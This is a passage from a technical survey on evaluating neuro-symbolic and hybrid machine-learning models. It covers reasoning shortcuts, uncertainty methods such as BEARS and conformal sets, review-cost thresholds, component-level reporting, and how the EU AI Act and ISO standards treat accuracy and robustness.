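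The most direct check on a trained model is a table comparing true concepts with predicted ones. One summary of this table is concept collapse, $1 - p/m$, where $m$ is the number of possible concept combinations and $p$ is the number the model ever predicts. The score rises if the model labels every pedestrian as a red light, because it then predicts fewer combinations. It can stay at zero if the model swaps pedestrians and red lights, since the model can do this and still predict every combination.

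When no concept labels exist, the evaluator can train several models to high label accuracy and compare the concepts they learn. Disagreement is a sign of shortcuts, but agreement is only weak evidence against them because all the models may have learned the same shortcut.

A few concept labels can remove much of the ambiguity. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* uses a single labelled image of each digit to establish what that digit looks like. However, the 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues reports that both full concept labelling and labelled examples of this kind worked on arithmetic and logic puzzles but failed on a real driving dataset.

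### Making models doubt ambiguous concepts

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, tried to make models less confident in concepts affected by shortcuts. BEARS trains several networks one after another, usually five to ten, and rewards each for predicting the right labels and for predicting different concepts from the earlier networks. It then averages their concept probabilities. If half the networks classify a pedestrian as a red light and half do not, the average is uncertain.

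One test used sums of two handwritten digits from 0 to 4. The training data contained only some of the possible pairs, chosen so that only the zero could be identified unambiguously from the labels. DeepProbLog is a neuro-symbolic model that applies logical rules to concept probabilities. The table shows expected calibration errors for DeepProbLog alone and with three additions.

| | Labels, familiar pairs | Concepts, familiar pairs | Labels, new pairs | Concepts, new pairs |
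|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| With probabilistic concepts | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| With an ordinary ensemble | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| With BEARS | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Label accuracy on familiar pairs was at least 90%, with a calibration error of 2 points, but the concepts were right only about 43% of the time, and label accuracy fell almost to zero on new pairs. An evaluator who checked only the labels on familiar pairs would miss both problems. BEARS nearly halved the concept calibration error on familiar pairs, but label error rose somewhat. The remaining concept error of 0.37 is far from good calibration, and lowering confidence does not correct the concepts themselves.

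The figures also show why a report must define what counts as a concept prediction. A model that is right 43% of the time can be overconfident by at most 57 points on average, but the calibration error is 69 points. The accuracy figure probably refers to single digits and the calibration figure to pairs.

On the driving dataset, BEARS cut the calibration error for all concepts together from 0.84 to 0.58, while probabilistic concepts reached 0.68. For the concepts that determine whether to go forward or stop, BEARS cut it from 0.75 to 0.14. Its uncertainty estimates also helped to choose what to label. In a task with coloured shapes, requesting labels where BEARS gave the highest uncertainty raised concept accuracy above 90% with 50 labels, while random choice levelled off at around 75%.

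Later methods try to represent this doubt without a specially trained ensemble. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) mentions two. One adds a training penalty that favours equal probabilities for concept combinations that the labels do not distinguish, and the other lets the network represent dependence between concepts. NeSyDM, which is based on a diffusion model, also aims to make a model aware of its shortcuts.

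The driving example shows why dependence matters. Suppose the car has to stop and the network can't distinguish whether the cause is a pedestrian or a red light. If it treats the two as independent and gives each a probability of 0.5, the probability that neither is present is 0.25, and the probability of stopping falls to 0.75. Training penalizes this, so the network learns to predict one cause with high confidence. A joint distribution can give each cause alone a probability of 0.5, which leaves no probability that neither is present.

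Equal probabilities represent ignorance, but they are not always calibrated. If red lights cause 80% of stops, a model that always gives them a probability of 50% is miscalibrated. The evaluator still needs a sample with labelled concepts to check calibration.

### Conformal sets for concepts and labels

Prediction sets are another way to express doubt about concepts. In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) apply conformal prediction to both layers. They argue that the sets should contain the truth at a guaranteed rate, agree with the rules and be as small as possible.

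The COCOCO method first builds a set of labels and a set of concept combinations separately. It then removes every combination that doesn't lead to a label in the label set, and every label that no combination in the concept set supports. Suppose the task is to add two digits, the concept set is {(3, 4), (5, 4)} and the label set is {7, 8}. The combinations give 7 and 9, so only (3, 4) and 7 remain. One pass is always enough, and it leaves the largest fully consistent part of the two sets.

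Removing candidates from a set can also remove the correct one. Suppose the original concept set misses the true concepts with probability at most $\beta$, and the original label set misses the true label with probability at most $\alpha$. If the rules are complete and correct, each revised set contains the true value with probability at least $1-\alpha-\beta$. If both original sets have 90% coverage, only 80% coverage is therefore guaranteed after revision.

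An experiment with DeepProbLog as the model compared COCOCO with an earlier method that revises only the label set. The target for each original set was 90%.

| Dataset | Concept combinations per set, earlier method → COCOCO | Concept coverage, earlier method → COCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5.3 → 2.9 | 91% → 83% |
| Animals and vehicles | 6.3 → 5.9 | 92% → 84% |
| Restaurant reviews | 75.1 → 53.5 | 90% → 83% |
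| Digit sums with shortcuts | 100 → 12.1 | 100% → 90% |

The label sets were the same for both methods. On the digit sums, the earlier method returned all 100 possible pairs, which gave the user no information about the digits. COCOCO narrowed them to about twelve. A set of more than 50 combinations for a restaurant review is still too large to be very useful.

Consistency with a rule does not show that a prediction is accurate. DeepProbLog's single predictions for the digit sums always obeyed the rule of addition, but both digits were right only 13% of the time.

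Incomplete rules weaken the guarantee. In the dataset of animals and vehicles, dogs have the same listed concepts as horses, as do cars and trucks, so the rules recover the right label only 80% of the time even when the concepts are correct. The guaranteed label coverage therefore drops to $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.1 = 62\%$. The measured coverage was 89%, well above this bound.

A variant lets the user limit the size of the sets and then reports the coverage this allows. With at most two labels and five concept combinations per chest X-ray, the label sets contained the truth 91% of the time (target 82%) and the concept sets 89% of the time (target 77%).

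All these methods need labelled concepts for calibration. The standard version builds a separate set for each concept and then combines them, so it must divide the allowed error rate among the concepts. To get 90% coverage of three concepts together, each concept's set needs about 96.7% coverage. With many concepts, the sets become large and slow to compute.

### Confidence in hand-designed image features

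*Uncertainty-Aware Decomposed Hybrid Networks* (Ditzel, Jaziri and colleagues, 2025) puts the readable part of the model first. Fixed formulas extract colour and texture from an image, and a neural network then recognizes the object. The formulas also produce a confidence value for each pixel, and the network's first layers give less weight to uncertain pixels.

One formula divides a pixel's red value by the sum of its red, green and blue values. The result is less sensitive to shadows but unreliable in dark areas. If noise adds 2 to the red value of a dark pixel with values (10, 11, 10), the red share rises from 0.32 to 0.36. The same noise in a pixel with values (200, 220, 200) raises the share by only 0.002. The method estimates the camera's noise, calculates its effect on the formula and then estimates the probability that the pixel is coloured rather than grey.

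In tests on German traffic signs, the design was most useful when there were few or no labelled images. Its confidence values describe pixels, so a high value does not mean that the predicted sign is right, and an evaluator has to check the label's calibration separately. Adding known noise to the images would show whether pixel confidence falls where the extracted colours become unstable. Setting every pixel's confidence to 1 and retraining would show how much the confidence weighting contributes.

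### What accuracy shows about injected rules

In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge injection by building correct and deliberately wrong rules into a three-layer network and measuring accuracy and run time. The rules for the 1994 census data came from a decision tree, and the rules for a dataset about where cells cut and join genetic sequences came from human experts.

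| Rules and training data | Census income, accuracy | Gene splicing, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No rules, 70% of the data | 85.52% | 94.37% |
| Correct rules, 70% | 85.85% | 94.65% |
| Wrong rules, 70% | 84.13% | 92.42% |
| No rules, 30% of the data | 83.62% | 91.62% |
| Correct rules, 30% | 85.07% | 93.04% |

Correct rules helped most when training data were scarce. With more data, the gain was only about 0.3 points, which would be three of the roughly 960 sequences in a single test split of the gene data. The rules also slowed training. On the census data, with 70% of the records used for training, run time rose from 42 to 69 seconds.

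On the census data, wrong rules lowered accuracy by 1.7 points compared with correct ones. The loss may be small because the network learned to ignore the wrong rules, or because it applied them but they covered few people. A rule that covers 2% of cases can lower accuracy by at most 2 points. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, and the difference matters to anyone who adds a rule for safety. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the network's confidence is calibrated or whether the network would still apply the rules in a different population.

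A rule-violation rate would be a useful supplement. For a rule $r$ that predicts label $y_r$ whenever its conditions hold, it is

$$
V_r = \frac{\#\{i : x_i \text{ meets the conditions of } r \text{ and } f(x_i) \neq y_r\}}{\#\{i : x_i \text{ meets the conditions of } r\}}.
$$

One of the census rules predicts a high income for married people above a certain level of education. Suppose 2,000 people in the test set meet its conditions and the network predicts a low income for 440 of them, a violation rate of 22%. If the same network without injected rules had a rate of 25%, the injection barely changed how often the network predicts a low income for these people. The same comparison for a wrong rule would show whether injecting it had affected the network's predictions.

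The calculation doesn't require true outcomes, so the evaluator can repeat it on new or altered records. If true outcomes are available, the evaluator can also check how often the predictions that break the rule are correct. A network that breaks the rule mostly for real exceptions is better than one that always follows it, unless the rule is a strict requirement.

A neuro-symbolic model's rate of rule violations has to be calculated from the true concepts. DeepProbLog's outputs always satisfy its rules given the concepts it predicts, even if it has failed to detect a pedestrian. For a self-driving car, the rate should measure how often the car fails to stop when a pedestrian is really there.

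## Choosing the measures, setting thresholds and reporting the result

Few evaluators have the data or time to run every test described so far. A measure is worth the effort if the result could change what someone does with the model, so the choice of measures depends on how the model will be used.

| Use | Minimum set of measures |
|---|---|
| Every output takes effect automatically | Error rate of each component, overall and for each affected group; calibration of each component, if anyone uses the probabilities; label flips under realistic input errors; transparency, tracked after launch |
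| Staff recheck doubtful cases | Selective error of each component at the planned acceptance rate; calibration of each component; the share of errors that reviewers catch; how often a small input error moves a case out of review |
| An authority certifies the rules alone | Error rate and stated confidence of each rule on held-out cases that reach it; transparency; distance to a route flip; the range of training records behind each rule |

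An automatic system doesn't reject any predictions, so how well confidence ranks them matters little. Calibration matters if the probability is used in a later calculation, such as pricing a loan. A developer who plans to retrain the model should add the retraining test in all three uses.

If people review some of the cases, the signal that sends a case to them needs its own test. ISO (2025), in a draft standard on the robustness of neural networks, similarly says that when a system hands control to an operator in unusual conditions, the assessment can focus on whether the system detects those conditions. The evaluator should test the signal that staff will actually use, because a hybrid's route often doesn't identify doubtful cases well.

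A certificate for the rules applies only to the region they cover, and it can be independent of the black box only if the rules' own conditions determine which cases they receive. In Wielinga and Heyninck's hybrid, the black box's confidence determines this. Replacing the black box would therefore send the same rules different cases, and their certified error rate might no longer hold.

### Turning error rates into costs

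Suppose a wrong decision costs 10 units and a human review costs 1. If reviewers catch every error, reviewing Model A's 300 black-box cases costs 300 units and saves 750, while reviewing its 700 rule cases costs 700 and saves 350. For Model B, reviewing the black-box cases costs 300 and saves 330, and reviewing the rule cases costs 700 and saves 770.

The best policy for A is therefore to review only the black-box cases, which lowers the total cost from 1,100 to 650. The best policy for B is to review every case, which lowers the total cost from 1,100 to 1,000. The two models have the same accuracy and transparency, but A is much cheaper to run with reviewers.

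Real reviewers miss some errors and overturn some correct predictions. Let $L$ be the cost of an error, $r$ the cost of a review, $d$ the share of errors the reviewer corrects and $b$ the share of correct predictions the reviewer wrongly changes. For cases with error rate $e$, the average net saving per review is

$$
L\,[\,e\,d - (1-e)\,b\,] - r,
$$

so review pays when

$$
e > \frac{r/L + b}{d + b}.
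$$

With perfect review, the break-even error rate is 10%. It rises to 12.5% if reviewers correct only 80% of errors, and to 14.6% if they also change 2% of correct predictions to incorrect ones. The table shows the net saving for each set of cases.

| Cases reviewed | Perfect review | Corrects 80% of errors | Also spoils 2% of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, black box | +450 | +300 | +255 |
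| A, rules | −350 | −420 | −553 |
| B, black box | +30 | −36 | −89 |
| B, rules | +70 | −84 | −209 |

Reviewing A's black-box cases is still justified after both changes, but reviewing B's is no longer justified once reviewers miss more than about 9% of errors. An organisation can estimate $d$ and $b$ by putting cases with known outcomes into the normal review queue, without telling the reviewers which they are.

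Reviewing by component is also fairly crude. In the earlier example, A's black box was wrong on 60 of its 150 harder cases and 15 of its 150 easier ones. Perfect review of the harder half gains 450 and perfect review of the easier half gains nothing, so half the reviews bring the whole benefit. A's weakest rule makes 17 errors in 140 cases, so perfect review of that rule gains 30, even though reviewing all the rules together loses 350. If reviewers correct 80% of errors, the gain from reviewing the weakest rule becomes a loss of 4.

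### Setting the thresholds

If confidence is well calibrated, the break-even error rate gives a confidence threshold. With perfect review, staff should recheck any prediction with a confidence below $1 - r/L$, which is 0.90 here. If Model A's confidence is 0.89 for every case, all 1,000 cases go to review, including the 700 rule cases that aren't worth reviewing. Recalibrating each component separately gives the rule cases a confidence of 0.95 and the black-box cases 0.75, so only the black-box cases go to review.

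Some errors can be more serious than others. Chandrasekaran writes the loss as the average of $C(y, g(x))$, the penalty for taking action $g(x)$ when the true answer is $y$, and leaves whoever deploys the model to set the penalties. Suppose that in the COMPAS task the penalty is 20 for a wrong "re-offence" prediction, 5 for a wrong "no re-offence" prediction and 1 for a review that always gives the right answer. Staff should then review "re-offence" predictions with confidence below 0.95 and "no re-offence" predictions with confidence below 0.80. Chandrasekaran also recommends keeping such thresholds outside the model, as a recorded policy, and storing the threshold in force with each prediction. An auditor can then reconstruct why a case did or didn't go to review.

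Test thresholds are easy to adjust after the results are known. The ISO draft requires evaluators to fix and justify each threshold before the assessment, to judge each part of the model's domain against its own threshold, and to apply the same thresholds to fresh data once the model is in use. A hybrid's covered and deferred regions could be treated as separate parts. The draft doesn't mention hybrids, but it allows evaluators to divide the data into regions if they justify why the division doesn't skew the result.

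A certifier who sets a threshold should also specify how to treat sampling error. If the rules' error rate must be below 6%, Model A's measured rate of 5% is under the limit, but its 95% interval extends to 6.9%. The certifier can require the whole interval to lie below the limit, in which case Model A needs more test cases, or accept the measured rate and a greater risk of approving rules that are too inaccurate.

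### A one-page report for Models A and B

The report below covers the version of the two models that gives every case a confidence of 0.89. It uses 1,000 test cases per model, and each model's transparency is 70%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 73%. The last column shows how often the route changes after a one-step error in one field of the record. Model A's route changes come from the earlier input test, and Model B's are newly invented figures. Brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals.

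| Model and part | Cases | Error rate, % | Confidence minus accuracy, points | Route flips, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rules | 700 | 5.0 (3.6 to 6.9) | −6.0 (−7.4 to −4.1) | 10.0 (8.0 to 12.4) |
| A, black box | 300 | 25.0 (20.4 to 30.2) | +14.0 (+9.4 to +19.2) | 13.3 (9.9 to 17.6) |
| A, whole | 1,000 | 11.0 (9.2 to 13.1) | 0.0 (−1.8 to +2.1) | 11.0 (9.2 to 13.1) |
| B, rules | 700 | 11.0 (8.9 to 13.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to +2.5) | 4.0 (2.8 to 5.7) |
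| B, black box | 300 | 11.0 (7.9 to 15.0) | 0.0 (−3.1 to +4.0) | 4.0 (2.3 to 6.9) |
| B, whole | 1,000 | 11.0 (9.2 to 13.1) | 0.0 (−1.8 to +2.1) | 4.0 (3.0 to 5.4) |

The two models have matching error and calibration in the whole-model rows, so only the component rows show that A's black box is inaccurate and overconfident. Both of B's components have error rates above 10%, the break-even point for perfect review, but both intervals include 10%, so the test doesn't establish that reviewing B's cases would be worth the cost.

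When confidence varies within a component, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a single signed difference, so the report should add the component's expected calibration error. If the developer retrains often, the report should also give the share of cases with an unstable label or route, which was 38% in Model A's retraining test. The rest of the report should list the versions of the rules and the black box, the source and dates of the test cases, the input changes tried, and the thresholds and costs agreed beforehand.

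The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from sampling these particular test cases. They do not account for differences in another population or for changes the supplier has made to the black box since the test.

### Attempts at a combined assessment

Several groups have tried to assess robustness, confidence and interpretability together. In *Machine learning models' assessment*, Sousa, Paredes and colleagues (2024) tested four models that predict death within six months of admission for heart attack or unstable angina. They used records of 1,544 patients from a hospital in Coimbra and compared the models with GRACE, a points score that doctors already use.

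| Model | Stability (−1 to 1) | 95% interval for performance, % | Agreement with GRACE (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.506 | 68.2 to 76.6 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | 0.634 | 67.3 to 79.6 | 0.66 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.606 | 67.9 to 79.2 | 0.26 |
| Decision tree | 0.648 | 59.4 to 77.1 | 0.66 |
| Rule-based model | 0.506 | 68.9 to 80.1 | 0.83 |

Stability is high when patients with similar records get the same label. Performance is the geometric mean of the share of deaths and the share of survivals that the model identifies correctly. The last column measures interpretability by comparing each model's ranking of the most important features with GRACE's.

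The decision tree was the most stable model but had the widest interval. Sousa and colleagues warn against judging a model by its stability alone. They gave no overall score and judged the rule-based model the best compromise.

An overall score could easily have favoured another model. Rescaling each measure so that the worst of the four new models gets 0 and the best gets 1 gives a plain average of 0.81 for logistic regression and 0.67 for the rule-based model. With the other two measures weighted equally, the rule-based model comes first only if stability has less than about a fifth of the weight. Including GRACE in the rescaling puts the decision tree ahead of the rule-based model, although neither model has changed.

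The interval shows how precisely the study measured performance, not whether a patient's stated risk is believable. Agreement with GRACE doesn't measure whether people can read the model, because a black box that ranked the features in GRACE's order would score 1. The rule-based model is the closest to a hybrid, since a machine-learning model selects which rules apply to each patient, but the assessment doesn't separate mistakes in that selection from mistakes in the rules.

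Robuscope, a tool from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, covers confidence in more detail. Its sample report, *Results of the Robustness Evaluation*, is for a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs with an accuracy of 83%. The classifier's overall calibration error is 0.04, but the error is 0.11 for cats and 0.01 for trucks. When predictions with confidence below 65% are rejected, accepted errors fall from 16.7% to 8.3% of all photographs, while 75.9% of all photographs are still accepted and correctly classified. Among accepted predictions alone, the error rate is 9.9%.

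The tool's "prediction stability" is the gap between the two highest class probabilities, calculated without changing the input. With two classes and a confidence of $c$, the gap is $2c - 1$, so it gives no information beyond the confidence. For the COMPAS examples in the first section, it would be 0.80 for the 27-year-old with six prior crimes and 0.40 for the 45-year-old with two, although a small error in the record is more likely to reroute the 27-year-old. The ISO draft also risks confusing confidence with robustness. It suggests that low entropy across predictions indicates robustness, but an overconfident model also has low entropy.

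Robuscope's sample report includes no measure of interpretability and no breakdown by component. Analysing the covered and deferred cases as separate datasets would provide that breakdown.

Combining measures into one score lets a good result on one measure offset a bad result on another. For example, high transparency could make up for an overconfident black box, and Models A and B would get the same score on any combination of overall accuracy and transparency. A single score is useful for narrowing down hundreds of candidate models before the full tests, or for triggering alerts in daily monitoring. Using one is safer if every component must first meet a minimum on each measure. Expected cost is also a single score, but its weights are costs that people can check and dispute, so it is the best choice when those costs are known.

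### What rules and standards require

According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics. *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose, which supports choosing measures by use. Article 15 doesn't specify a metric or a minimum figure. It also doesn't require results by component, so on its wording alone a provider could declare 89% accuracy for both Model A and Model B.

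A 2026 amendment postponed these obligations, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system that meets an officially published European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. By October 2026 only one such standard, on quality management, was out. The planned standards on accuracy and robustness are at an early stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page for the first and its page for the second both give a project start of 4 August 2026.

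The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers only the robustness of neural networks, so a hybrid of rules and a random forest falls outside it. The first part, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview of methods. The second, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods, which prove properties of a network mathematically. The third, on statistical methods, is a draft that ISO's page lists as under development. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to the ISO project record. The draft requires evaluators to judge each part of the domain separately, which comes closest to requiring results for each component, but the evaluators choose the parts.

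ISO/IEC 4213, a standard on measuring classification performance, would be relevant whatever kind of black box a hybrid uses. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed it as under development in July 2026.

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist for clinical prediction models, recommends performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic groups. It sets no minimum performance thresholds and has no item on the components of a hybrid, but authors could report covered and deferred patients as two subgroups.
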